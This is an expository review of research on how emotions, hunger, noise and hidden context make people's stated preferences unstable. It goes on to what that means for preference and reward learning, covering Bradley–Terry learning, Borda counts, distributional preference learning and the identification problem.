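An emotion can change how people rank goods against each other, and not just against money, only if it affects some goods more than others. Motoki and Sugiura (2018), in *Disgust, Sadness, and Appraisal*, tested this with 24 students in Japan. In each of 120 trials, a student looked at a disgusting, sad or neutral picture for three seconds, then rated from 1 to 8 how much they liked a food or a household product. Disgusting pictures lowered food ratings by about 1.5 points compared with neutral ones. On average, the students rated foods 0.44 points below household products after disgusting pictures and 0.30 points above them after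 sad ones.

The swing of 0.74 is large enough to distinguish from zero in such a small sample, although neither 0.44 nor 0.30 is on its own. Differences between people can't explain the swing, because the same people gave both sets of ratings. The result fits the idea that disgust is a warning about contamination, which is a danger with food but not with sponges. It is less clear how long the effect lasts, because people gave each rating immediately after seeing the picture.

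Mood might change people's preferences by changing how food tastes. Platte, Herbert and colleagues (2013), in *Oral Perceptions of Fat and Taste Stimuli Are Modulated by Affect*, had 80 people rate the intensity of sweet, savoury, sour, bitter and fatty liquids after happy, sad and neutral films. Across the whole group, only the sour liquid's rating changed, and it was higher after both the happy and the sad film. The study didn't measure how much people liked the liquids, so it counts against only this possible explanation.

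### Emotions and risky bets

The largest studies of passing emotions have looked at risk-taking and found little effect. *Incidental emotions and financial risk-taking* (2026) recruited 7,000 people online and used film clips to make them calm, happy, afraid, sad, or a mix of sad, angry and disgusted. A control group saw no clips. The clips changed people's emotions strongly, but all the groups took about the same amount of risk in a task with real money at stake. *On the priming of risk preferences*, by Alempaki, Starmer and Tufano, ran experiments with over 1,900 people and likewise found no systematic effect from bringing good or bad experiences to mind.

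Smaller studies disagree even about whether better moods go with more or less risk-taking. *Chasing emotional losses* links worse moods to more risk-taking, between people and within the same person, but also lists earlier studies that linked better moods to more risk-taking. Masters, Lloyd and Starmer (2025), in *Do emotional carryover effects carry over?*, showed 186 students a nature film, a frightening scene from *The Shining* or news footage about mad cow disease, then measured how much they valued lotteries with a £12 prize. The frightening scene and the news footage affected men's valuations but not women's. Students who reported more fear after the frightening scene valued the lotteries no differently from those who reported less, so fear may not have caused the effect.

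The 2026 study's null result for gambles weakens the case that sadness changes the price people put on a water bottle, because the study also used film clips and had far larger groups. It doesn't rule out that effect, since the result is for gambles. If incidental emotions do affect preferences, the effects seem to be modest and specific to certain emotions and goods.

### Hunger now and hunger next week

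Hunger has clearer effects. In *Predicting Hunger* (Read and van Leeuwen, 1998), researchers had 200 employees of firms in Amsterdam choose a free snack that they would receive a week later, either right after lunch or late in the afternoon. Some made this choice after lunch, when most people are full, and others late in the afternoon, when most are hungry. The healthy options were apples and bananas, and the unhealthy ones were chocolate bars, crisps and nuts.

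| Share choosing an unhealthy snack for next week | Will be hungry then | Will be full then |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry now | 78% | 44% |
| Full now | 56% | 26% |

The difference between the columns makes sense, since people may well want something more filling when they are hungry. The difference between the rows is harder to justify, because people who were going to eat the snack under the same conditions chose differently because of how hungry they were a week earlier. On average, present hunger raised the share of unhealthy choices by 20 percentage points and expected hunger raised it by 32. However, time of day is only a proxy for hunger, and people are probably also more tired late in the afternoon.

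When the researchers came back with the snacks, they let everyone choose again. About 70 of the 99 people who had picked a healthy snack switched to an unhealthy one, while only about 5 of the 101 who had picked an unhealthy snack switched the other way. Read and van Leeuwen attribute this to the extra weight that people give to immediate pleasure. Hunger alone doesn't explain it, because people who were full on both occasions also switched. Suppose a chocolate bar has a benefit of 100 when eaten and 100 later, an apple has a benefit of 25 when eaten and 200 later, and a person counts all future benefits at half their value. When the person chooses a snack to eat right away, the bar is worth 100 + 50 = 150 and the apple 25 + 100 = 125. When they choose a week ahead, all the benefits are in the future, so the bar is worth 50 + 50 = 100 and the apple 12.5 + 100 = 112.5. The person therefore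 picks the apple a week ahead but the bar when the snacks arrive, even though none of the four benefits has changed.

### Predicting what another state will be like

People have difficulty imagining what they would want in a different bodily or emotional state, which the economist George Loewenstein calls an empathy gap. For example, people may plan to skip breakfast after a huge dinner and then wake up hungry. This is a cold-to-hot gap, in which someone who is calm or full underestimates how strongly they will want something later. Someone who shops for food while hungry and buys too much shows the opposite, a hot-to-cold gap.

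Read and van Leeuwen describe several other examples. In one experiment, people chose between a chocolate bar and the answers to a general knowledge quiz. Those who chose before trying the questions were much more likely to take the chocolate, apparently because they didn't foresee how curious they would become. People who had never held a hand in ice-cold water greatly underestimated how much it would hurt. Male students underestimated how much sexual arousal would affect their behaviour.

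In the snack experiment, people corrected for the difference between their current and future hunger, but not by enough. Full people choosing for an afternoon when they expected to be full picked an unhealthy snack 26% of the time, and hungry people choosing for an afternoon when they expected to be hungry did so 78% of the time. If full people had anticipated their hunger perfectly, they would also have picked an unhealthy snack 78% of the time when choosing for a hungry afternoon. They did so 56% of the time, a little over half of the way from 26% to 78%. Hungry people choosing for a time when they would be full picked one 44% of the time, about two thirds of the way from 78% to 26%.

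Asking hungry people to answer as if they had just eaten might therefore correct for their hunger only partly. Nobody gave the employees in Amsterdam that instruction, and a direct reminder might have helped. In the weather study, mentioning the rain was enough to remove its apparent effect. But the students only had to recognise that the rain had nothing to do with how their lives were going, whereas a hungry person has to work out what they would want if they weren't hungry.

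## When answers change over time, is it noise or a change of mind?

Someone who picks the call over the run one week and the run the next may have changed their mind. They may also have a slight but steady preference, with chance deciding some of their answers, or no preference at all. All three cases can produce the same pair of answers, but a learner should treat them differently. It should follow a lasting change, average out chance variation, and infer nothing from an answer that has no preference behind it.

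### Survey answers without opinions

The classic evidence comes from interviews with the same American voters in 1956, 1958 and 1960. *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (Converse, 1964) reported that on a typical policy question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with 10 in 20 if they had tossed coins. *Nonattitudes* (Smith, 1981), a review of the debate that followed, reported correlations of about 0.3 to 0.5 between answers given two years apart.

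Converse found that people's 1956 answers predicted their 1960 answers as well as their 1958 answers did. If people had gradually changed their minds, the older answers should have predicted less well. For example, a correlation of 0.4 over two years would shrink to about 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 over four. Converse concluded that most people either held a fixed opinion or had none and answered more or less at random. Such answers became known as non-attitudes.

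If a share s of people have fixed opinions and the rest answer at random, with equal chances of taking either side, the share who take the same side twice is s + (1 − s)/2. If that share is 13/20, then s = 0.3, so under this account 70% have no opinion. The account fitted best for a question about whether government or private business should provide things like housing and electric power. Converse estimated that fewer than 20% of the electorate had a real opinion on it.

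But weak opinions could produce the same figures. Suppose each person leans towards one side and gives that answer 77% of the time. Two answers from the same person will then match 65% of the time, whether they are two years apart or four. A third interview wouldn't separate the two accounts, since under both just under half of people take the same side all three times. Even a fourth would barely separate them (39% would take the same side every time if most people answered at random, and 36% if everyone leaned). According to Smith, several of Converse's critics held a similar view, that people had stable attitudes and the survey questions measured them badly. Converse had found that people who brought up an issue unprompted gave much steadier answers to the same questions. This shows that the wording could draw steady answers from some people, but it fits either account.

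Some people do answer without having an opinion. In a 1978 experiment that Smith describes, 4.7% of people said they didn't know where they stood between liberal and conservative when the question didn't mention that option, and 22.4% said so when it did. Smith argues that attitudes and non-attitudes lie on a continuum, and that Converse's two groups hide this.

Later work on a wider range of questions also found that most changes in people's answers don't last. In *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (2020), Kiley and Vaisey tested 183 survey items and found that people mostly fluctuate around settled views. In *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* (2021), they reached a similar conclusion from over 500 questions. However, these surveys followed people for only a few years. *Change in personal culture over the life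 course* (2023) draws on six much longer-running surveys and points to growing evidence that major life transitions can change attitudes permanently.

Non-attitudes may also be common in the data that companies use to train chatbots. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues looked for people in the PRISM dataset who had scored the same reply to the same prompt more than once. One person gave a routine reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers found 44 cases in which the scores differed by at least 15 points. They classified 25 of these as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences, which people form when asked. They relied heavily on content to make this distinction, assuming that nobody could have a real preference about a greeting. The split therefore reflects which prompts came up twice more than what the raters were thinking.

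In a second dataset, where people rated how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100, the more consistent half of the raters gave scores about 13 points higher on average. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency isn't symmetric noise that averages out. The limits of the scale may explain part of the link between consistency and higher scores, because someone who rates almost everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. But a learner that discards inconsistent raters will still learn a stricter standard of harm.

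### Who should get the kidney?

Surveys two years apart can't show whether people waver from day to day. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people in up to ten sessions over two weeks which of two imaginary patients should receive the only available kidney. They ran two small studies and analysed answers from 19 people in one and 52 in the other. Each session had 60 comparisons, including six that appeared in every session with the details rearranged to make them harder to recognise.

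In the larger study, the patients differed in characteristics such as how long they had waited and how many years of life they would gain. People gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time on the three easy repeated comparisons, and 86% to 88% of the time on the three hard ones. Only 5 of the 52 people never changed their answer to any of the six.

The best predictor of wavering was how close the call was. The researchers fitted a Bradley–Terry model to each person's choices, and people wavered most when the two patients had similar scores in the model. Someone whose utilities never changed would show the same pattern, so wavering on close calls is not evidence of a change of mind. Haste doesn't seem to be the reason, because on each of the hard comparisons people took longer over the answers that departed from their usual choice (13.7 seconds against 9.1 in one case). The number of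 differences between the patients doesn't explain it either, since in one of the easy comparisons the patients differed in all five characteristics.

To look for changes in how people decided, Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. In the larger study, two models of the same person made the same prediction for 79.6% of pairs on average, compared with 73.4% for models of two different people. The gap is small partly because 60 answers are only enough to estimate a model roughly. When the researchers simulated people who applied one fixed rule without error, models from different sessions still matched on only 88.6% of pairs. More than half of the disagreement between models of the same person would therefore have appeared even if nobody had changed how they decided.

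The researchers take the remaining nine-point gap as evidence that people changed how they decided. That conclusion may be premature, because the simulated people always chose according to their utilities. Someone with fixed utilities who occasionally picked the other patient by chance would also fall below 88.6%, and a simulation of such people would have been a fairer comparison.

### Stable answers and stable models

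Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a larger study with up to five sessions, about two days apart on average. They analysed the 404 people who completed at least three sessions and passed the attention checks. The patients now had eight characteristics, and six of each session's 60 comparisons appeared twice. In the easiest of these repeated comparisons, seven characteristics favoured one patient and one favoured the other, while in the hardest, four favoured each.

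Response stability in the study is the share of times a person gives their usual answer to a repeated comparison. On average, people departed from their usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time, and more often when the choice was harder. Any two of a person's answers to the same comparison would differ more often than that. For someone who gives their usual answer 80% of the time, two answers would differ 32% of the time. Because the usual answer is whichever one a person gives more often, someone who answered six times by tossing a coin would score about 66% on average, not 50%.

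The other measure, model stability, compares models fitted to a person's choices in two different sessions. The researchers had both models predict 10,000 random comparisons and corrected their rate of agreement for chance:

model stability = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two models agree on 80% of comparisons and would agree on 50% by chance, the score is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6.

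In the free evening example, a person can be stable on one measure but not the other. Suppose a researcher keeps asking whether the person prefers the call or the film, and the weight on lasting benefit rises from 0 to 1 between sessions. The person always chooses the call, so response stability is perfect, but the model has changed, and runs now beat calls. Suppose instead that the weight stays at 1/8 and the researcher keeps asking about the call and the run. The two are worth the same at that weight, so the person is equally likely to choose either each time, even though the weights don't change.

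Model stability fell slightly as the time between sessions grew, with a rank correlation of −0.12. By Converse's reasoning, this is a sign of lasting change, since pure noise would make two sessions disagree equally often regardless of the time between them. But the correlation is so weak that most of the disagreement must have other causes, including the imprecision of models fitted to 60 answers. The five sessions also spanned only about eight days, which is too short to detect slow changes.

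Keswani and colleagues then split people at the median on each measure, which gave four groups.

| Answers | Models | People | Characteristics the models relied on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Few at first, and fewer over time |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | More at first, but fewer over time |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Many throughout |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | The most, with large shifts in their weights |

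Because the cut-offs are medians, about half of the people count as unstable on each measure, however steady everyone is. The researchers report that the total shift in weights for the group in the bottom row rose strongly over the sessions. But they calculated this total by adding up the changes from each session to the next, so it could never fall, and random errors in the weights would also make it rise.

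The choices of people in the bottom row were harder to predict. Small neural networks, each trained on one person's choices, were wrong about that person's new choices 16 percentage points more often for this group than for the group that was stable on both measures. The gap was only 5 points for GPT-2, an early language model trained on everyone's choices together, but GPT-2 made more errors than the small networks for every group. In three of four tests, the networks' errors for the least stable people also grew with the number of questions since training. Noise alone would make predictions equally poor throughout, so some of these people's preferences seem to have changed.

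### Tired, decided or torn

Suppose someone weighs a patient's waiting time, dependants, drinking and expected years of life on Monday, but only expected years of life by Friday. They may be tired of the task and looking for a short cut, or they may have thought about what matters and decided that it is years of life. Both groups with stable answers simplified in this way, and Keswani and colleagues could not tell from the choices which explanation was right. The days of rest between sessions are weak evidence against ordinary fatigue, but boredom with the task could easily last a week.

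The people who kept using many characteristics are just as hard to interpret. They may not have formed a preference yet, or they may have thought that a decision about a kidney requires considering every detail afresh. Some may have been answering carelessly. People whose answers and models were both unstable answered faster than those whose answers alone were unstable, which fits carelessness but doesn't prove it.

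A choice can be close because someone is indifferent, as when deciding whether a runaway trolley should hit an old sandwich or a plastic bag, or because they are torn, as when deciding between their mother and 1,000 strangers. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, model this difference by adding up the considerations on each side separately. If the totals are 1 and 0 in one case and 10 and 9 in another, the Bradley–Terry model predicts the same 73% chance of choosing the side with the higher total, because it uses only the difference between the totals. In their account, a torn person who has to pick may do so arbitrarily or use a rule of thumb that doesn't reflect how they weigh the considerations.

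They also reread interviews in which 20 people talked through three kidney decisions each. One person, torn between a parent who would live 10 more years and a childless patient who would live 20, said "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." Flanigan and Si found signs of indecision in 18 of the 20 interviews. Their broad list of signs included hedging and self-correction, so the figure may partly reflect how people talk when they think aloud.

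Asking people for their reasons could help separate these explanations, but the reasons they give may not match their choices. Keswani and colleagues asked participants who finished all five sessions to score how much each characteristic had influenced them. The scores matched the models fitted to their choices worst for people with the most stable answers, who said they had used more characteristics than their choices showed. Even if someone has changed their mind, whether a learner should serve the earlier or the later view is a separate question.

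### When preferences move during the questioning

Many learners use active learning, in which they choose each new comparison based on the answers so far, usually picking one whose answer they can't yet predict. This reduces the number of questions needed when preferences are fixed. But the most informative comparisons are often close calls, and people in the kidney studies wavered most on those.

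Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (*On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, 2024) simulated people whose preferences changed partway through a series of up to 50 questions. Each simulated person scored options by a weighted sum of the options' features. After 10, 20 or 30 questions, some dropped every feature but one, some went from one feature to all of them, and some switched to entirely new weights. The researchers compared two kinds of active learning with a learner that asked random questions.

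Before the change, active learning was always more accurate than random questioning. The better of the two active methods picked the question expected to reduce its uncertainty most. With five features, it usually recovered well. When people dropped all but their most important feature after 10 questions, it overtook random questioning again within another 10. With ten features and a change after 20 or 30 questions, both active methods often did no better than random questioning for the rest of the session, and sometimes did worse. This was because they used the outdated answers both to estimate the weights and to choose the next question.

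The simulations also show that the benefit of active learning depends on the source of the noise. In one version, the weights stayed fixed and chance affected only the final choice, as in the Bradley–Terry model. The better active method still beat random questions here, even with a lot of noise. In another version, the weights varied around an average from one question to the next, as they might if a person's mood kept changing. Active learning then had almost no advantage.

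Letting people say they can't decide may help. In simulations with five features and fixed weights, Flanigan and Si found that learners needed considerably fewer questions when people could report being torn or indifferent. The learner can infer from such a report that the choice was close, whereas a forced choice may look like any other.

Keswani and colleagues suggest that when preferences change, a learner could ignore the first answers or give recent ones more weight. That is sensible if people are still working out what they think. But if they are getting tired, both methods give their most careful answers less weight than the ones where they took short cuts.

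## What does a standard learner do when the context is not recorded?

A learner can give recent answers more weight only if its data include dates. Many comparison datasets record little more than the options and the choice. Siththaranjan and colleagues write a person's utility as u(a, z), where a is the option and z is the hidden context. Their examples of z include the day of the week, the criterion a rater had in mind, the rater's identity and random errors of judgment. They assume that z varies at random from one comparison to the next. The learner never observes z, so it must assign each option a single number.

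Most later research on hidden context concerns disagreement between people. The same mathematics applies to one person whose mood changes, because a learner can't distinguish one person in three moods from three people when the data records neither names nor moods.

### The Borda theorem

Suppose the three contexts of the free evening are equally likely, and in each one the person always picks the option with the higher utility. Calls then beat runs two times out of three, runs beat films two times out of three, and calls always beat films. If a comparison of an option with itself counts as half a win, calls have a Borda count, or average rate of winning, of (1/2 + 2/3 + 1)/3 = 0.72, runs have 0.50, and films have 0.28.

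The theorem is that with unlimited data, and every pair compared equally often, Bradley–Terry learning ranks the options by Borda count. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. Fitting the model means minimising a loss, which is large when the model gives the observed choices a low probability. Let p(a, c) be the share of comparisons that a wins against c, û(a) the learned utility of a, and σ(x) the Bradley–Terry chance that an option wins when its utility is higher by x. At the minimum, a tiny change in û(a) makes no difference to the loss. This requires, for every option a,

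Σ σ(û(a) − û(c)) = Σ p(a, c), summing over every other option c

So each option's predicted wins must add up to its actual wins. Adding 1/2 to both sides, for the comparison of option a with itself, makes the right side the Borda count of a times the number of options. The left side becomes f(û(a)), where f(t) is the sum of σ(t − û(c)) over all options c. Since f is the same for every option and always rises with t, the option with the higher Borda count must have the higher learned utility.

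For the free evening, the learned utilities are about 1.15 for the call, 0 for the run and −1.15 for the film. The model therefore predicts that the call will beat the run 76% of the time and the film 91% of the time. The true figures are 67% and 100%. Both pairs add up to 167%, so the model gets the call's total right even though both of its predictions are wrong.

Halpern and colleagues trace the equation back to Zermelo's 1929 paper, although Zermelo assumed the Bradley–Terry model was true. Siththaranjan and colleagues applied the result to hidden context, with a proof that also covers a small penalty on large utilities. Without the penalty, an option that won every comparison would get an infinite utility. Their version assumes the context is unrelated to which pair comes up. If the person only had to choose between a run and a film when tired, for example, the film would win every time.

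In this idealised setting, the learner keeps any preference that holds in every context. If the call beats the film in every context, it also beats everything the film beats, so its Borda count is higher. But the proof lets each option have its own utility, whereas a real reward model computes all its scores from shared features. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a model whose score is a weighted sum of fixed features can reverse even a unanimous preference. One set of weights has to fit all the comparisons, and the weights that fit best overall may get the unanimous pair wrong.

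### A second film

Borda counts also depend on which other options are on the list. Suppose the question about tomorrow accounts for 65% of the comparisons, and the remainder are split equally between rested and tired evenings. The person now picks the run over the call 65% of the time and over the film 82.5% of the time. The run has the highest Borda count, 0.66 against 0.62 for the call.

If we add a second film so similar to the first that the person treats them alike, the call now leads the run by 0.71 to 0.70, even though the person still picks the run over the call 65% of the time. Each extra film like this raises the call's score relative to the run's, because the person picks the call over a film every evening but picks a film over the run when tired.

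Chatbots produce many versions of the same answer, so near-duplicates are common in their training data. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to replies that closely resemble others, though someone has to decide how to measure resemblance. They also report that many developers take a majority vote on each pair before training. This amounts to ranking each option by how many others it beats by majority vote, which would keep the run first here, but it requires several judgments of each pair.

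*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a more favourable result, by Xiao and colleagues, that Bradley–Terry learning respects majorities if a single rater labels each comparison. This is less reassuring when context is hidden, because if each pair comes up only once, its "majority" is one answer, given in whatever context the person happened to be in.

### Borda counts and average utilities

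With the three contexts again equally likely, the run has the highest average utility at 6.0, followed by the call at 5.3 and the film at 3.3. Averaging utility therefore picks the run, while the standard learner picks the call. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the difference arises because a Borda count averages an option's percentile within each context instead of its utility. The run's utility of 12 on the question about tomorrow ranks it first of three, and a utility of 5.1 would have given it the same percentile.

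The averages depend on the assumption that utilities in different contexts share a unit, so they don't show that the learner has made a mistake. If the utilities for tomorrow were 6, 2.5 and 1 instead of 12, 5 and 2, the call would have the highest average, at 4.5 against 4.0 for the run. The person's choices fit both sets of numbers. Borda counts don't need a common unit and are the same for both sets.

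In other cases a common unit seems reasonable and the Borda ranking looks bad. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which is American aid for poorer students. Suppose mentioning the grant has a utility of 10 for the 20% of users who could get it and −1 for everyone else. The average utility is 1.2, but the reply that mentions the grant loses 80% of comparisons, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

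The two rankings agree if, as the context changes, each option's utility varies around its own average independently of the others, and these deviations follow the same distribution for every option. Ordinary carelessness might come close to meeting this condition. Tiredness and changes of criterion usually won't, because they affect some options much more than others. On the free evening, for example, the run's utility ranges from 1 to 12, while the call's ranges only from 5 to 6.

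No method can always recover the averages from such data. Suppose someone picks the run over the film half the time. The run might be worth 3 more than the film on half of the evenings and 1 less on the rest, which averages to 1 more. Or it might be worth 1 more on half of them and 3 less on the rest, which averages to 1 less. Both cases produce the same choices, so any method must give the same ranking in both and be wrong in at least one. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) points out that opposed preferences can also produce the same data as indifference.

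### How much a single answer can reveal

That proof assumes that people never waver within a context, so their choices don't show how strong their preferences are. If people choose with Bradley–Terry randomness, they are more consistent when the difference in utility is larger, so their consistency reveals something about preference strength. But *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) proved that one comparison per user is still not enough to find the option with the highest average utility.

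A method's distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility of what the method picks, in the worst case. Utilities run from 0 to 1, and a higher β means that people choose more reliably. At β = 5, people pick an option worth 1 over an option worth 0 about 99.3% of the time. Even then, no method can guarantee more than about 39% of the best possible average utility. When β is large, the distortion of Bradley–Terry learning is at least about twice that of the best rule.

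The best rule in this sense is the maximal lottery, a random mixture of options that no other mixture beats more than half the time. In the 65% example, it always chooses the run, whether there is one film or two. These guarantees all concern worst cases, so they don't show how much a typical chatbot loses.

Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, get around the problem by repeating the same comparison several times within the same context. The learner doesn't have to know the context, only which answers share one. Suppose that in one context the run's utility is 1.10 higher than the film's, so the person picks the run 75% of the time. With a single answer, one of their estimators gives a difference of 0.50 on average. This average rises to 0.75 with two answers, 0.96 with four and 1.09 with ten. Estimates from single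 answers understate large differences most, so averaging them over many contexts can give the wrong ranking.

The number of repeats needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest gap in average utility that the learner has to detect. Halving Δ adds a fixed number of repeats, whereas with a simpler method it would quadruple the number needed. Aiyer and Shao proved that no method can improve on this logarithmic growth.

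The result depends on strong assumptions. The learner must know β, and every context must use the same scale from 0 to 1, a common unit that the free evening example lacks. Repeated answers must also be independent, but someone who hears the same question four times in an evening will probably remember what they said. Existing data also include far too few votes per person. Aiyer and Shao cite a dataset from LM Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, with 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, or fewer than three each.

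### Learning a spread of utilities

A learner that can't recover the averages might still detect where hidden context matters. Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed distributional preference learning, which gives each option a spread of possible utilities instead of one number. The spread is meant to represent variation between contexts, so it should remain even with unlimited data.

In the mean-and-variance version, the learner gives each option a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation s. When a person chooses a over b, the loss is

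−log Φ( (μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(s(a)² + s(b)²) )

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and the quantity inside the logarithm is the chance that a random draw from a's curve is higher than one from b's. An option whose mean is higher by 1 wins 92% of the time if both standard deviations are 0.5, but only 63% if one of them is 3 instead. The categorical version replaces the bell curve with a probability for each of several evenly spaced utilities.

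To summarise a whole dataset, the researchers defined

r² = variance of the means / (variance of the means + average variance within options)

An r² of 1 means the options account for all the variation in utility, and a lower value means hidden context accounts for more of it. For the free evening, the r² calculated from the true utilities is only 0.15, mostly because the run's utility varies so much. A learner would have to estimate r² from choices, which don't determine the units of utility.

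The researchers first tried the method on artificial options numbered from 0 to 1. Below 0.8, an option's utility equalled its number. At 0.8 and above, the utility was equally likely to be twice the number or zero, so its average still equalled the number. An option just below 0.8 won about 90% of its comparisons, while the option at 1 won only about 55%. The utilities that standard learning produced closely followed the Borda counts, as the theorem predicts, and the distributional learner correctly gave the options above 0.8 a wide spread of possible utilities.

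### Helpful and harmless replies

The main experiment, from 2023, used an Anthropic dataset in which raters had compared chatbot replies. For about half of the pairs they chose the more helpful and honest reply, and for the rest they chose the less harmful one. A learner trained on all the data without labels for the criterion could still infer it from most prompts, because the harmlessness half consisted largely of attempts to provoke bad behaviour. Models trained on the combined data learned to judge each kind of prompt by its own criterion. To hide the criterion completely, the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite criterion. Their results apply to that case and overstate the problem in the original dataset.

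| Version | r², helpful data | r², harmless data | r², combined data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-and-variance | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Categorical | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Mixing the criteria lowered r² in both versions. But the two versions give very different r² values for the same data, so a single value means little without another to compare it with. The 0.77 for harmlessness alone could reflect disagreement between raters, ambiguous instructions or a poor fit of the bell curves.

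The learner can also use the spread for risk-averse scoring, judging a reply by a low percentile of its distribution instead of the mean. Suppose one reply has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, and another has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.2. The first scores higher by its mean, but the second scores higher by its 1st percentile (0.53 versus −0.33). The researchers tested this on pairs of safe and harmful replies to requests designed to defeat a chatbot's safety training. They also checked how often each model agreed with raters about which reply to an ordinary request was more helpful.

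| Model and training data | Agreed with raters on helpfulness | Scored the harmful reply higher |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpful | 72.6% | 52.4% |
| Standard, harmless | 49.5% | 3.7% |
| Standard, combined | 68.2% | 25.1% |
| Mean-and-variance, combined | 68.4% | 30.5% |
| The same, risk-averse | 66.4% | 20.3% |
| Categorical, combined | 66.2% | 32.1% |
| The same, risk-averse | 66.2% | 13.4% |

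Learning a spread of scores did not help by itself, since both distributional models did worse than the standard model on the harmful replies until the researchers added risk aversion. The categorical model then made about half as many of these errors as the standard model, but lost two percentage points in helpfulness. The reward models were built on Llama 2, a small and now very old language model, and nobody trained a chatbot on their scores.

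Risk aversion suits this case because the bad outcome is a harmful reply. It would not lead the learner to mention the Pell Grant, because mentioning it is worth −1 to most users. The 1st percentile for mentioning it is therefore −1, below the 0 for saying nothing. In general, a risk-averse learner penalises anything that is valuable in some contexts and a nuisance in the rest.

### Tests on real disagreement

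Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, tested the mean-and-variance version on two datasets in which several people had judged each pair of chatbot replies. Raters diverged on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The researchers read a sample of these cases and attributed most of the disagreement to matters such as length, format and ambiguous requests. Only a minority of the cases involved errors in the replies.

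The original method predicted raters' choices only 53% of the time on MultiPref and 57% on HelpSteer2, compared with 66% and 68% for a Bradley–Terry model trained on majority votes. To test whether the methods could detect disagreement, the researchers measured how often each one ranked a strongly disputed pair as more disputed than an agreed one. Guessing would score 0.5. The original method scored 0.55 and 0.57, and Bradley–Terry models scored slightly below 0.5, so a small difference between the rewards they gave two responses was not a sign that raters disagreed.

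Zhang and colleagues then trained on graded answers, including ties and slight preferences, and let the utilities of two replies rise and fall together. The revised method matched the Bradley–Terry model's accuracy and scored 0.62 and 0.58 at detecting disagreement. Those scores are an improvement, but the method still can't reliably identify which individual comparisons depend on context.

Correlation matters because one context usually affects many options at once. Tiredness, for example, lowers the value of both a run and a swim. Someone might prefer the run to the swim every evening, even though the utility of each varies widely. A model with independent spreads would predict that they choose the run only about half the time.

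Pairwise choices can't reveal these correlations in general, as Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025) proved in *Learning Correlated Reward Models*. In their model, the utilities of all the options follow a joint normal distribution. If the means are equal, every pair splits 50–50 whatever the correlations are. Asking people to pick the best of three options does identify the correlations, up to shifts and rescalings that never affect a choice. Suppose the run, the swim and the film have equal means and equal spreads, but the run and the swim rise and fall almost together. The film is then the best of the three about half the time, instead of the third expected if the utilities were independent.

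Changing the question in other ways, such as letting people abstain, can also help. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) proves that some kinds of disagreement look identical when people must pick one of two options, and that the option to abstain can separate some of them. An abstention is still ambiguous, because the person may think the options are equal or be unable to compare them.

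## Can choices alone show which contexts reveal the real preference?

Suppose a learner does record the context, and knows that the person with the free evening picks the run when rested and the film when tired. It still has to interpret the reversal. The person may enjoy running less when tired, in which case both choices are right. The person may enjoy runs just as much when tired but fail to foresee it, in which case choosing the film is a mistake. Or the film may always be the better choice, and the person may overestimate when rested how much fun a run will be. These explanations predict the same choices but imply different advice.

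Behaviour depends on what people want, what they believe, how they feel and how they tend to go wrong, but a learner sees only the behaviour. Separating these causes is the identification problem. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, describe a student who starts a paper a month before it is due, expecting it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. The student probably underestimated the work and wanted to finish sooner. But a learner that treats all mistakes as random can't rule out that the student overestimated the work and wanted to finish even later. If the learner knew exactly how people go wrong, it could work backwards from their behaviour to their preferences, as *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022) points out, but learning both at once is difficult.

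### One policy, three kinds of agent

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, studied what a learner can infer if it assumes nothing about people's errors. They describe a person by a reward function, which gives each action in each situation a value between −1 and 1, and a planner, which turns the reward function into a policy specifying what the person does in every situation. The planner includes all of the person's reasoning, biases and limitations. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the learner already knows the whole policy, so watching the person for longer cannot help.

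Their first result is that every reward function fits every policy, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward function and produces the observed behaviour anyway. Three simple explanations fit any policy at all. For the choice between the run and the film, they look like this:

| Agent | Reward for the option picked | Reward for the other option | How the agent chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
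| Rational | 1 | 0 | Takes the higher reward |
| Anti-rational | −1 | 0 | Takes the lower reward |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Follows a fixed list |

All three agents run when rested and watch a film when tired. The rational agent gets what it wants, the anti-rational agent gets the opposite of what it wants, and the indifferent agent has no preference. An assistant that believed the wrong explanation could steer the person towards the worst possible evening. Regret measures how far the assistant's results fall short of the best possible. Whatever the assistant did, its regret would be at least half the maximum under some reward function that fits the choices.

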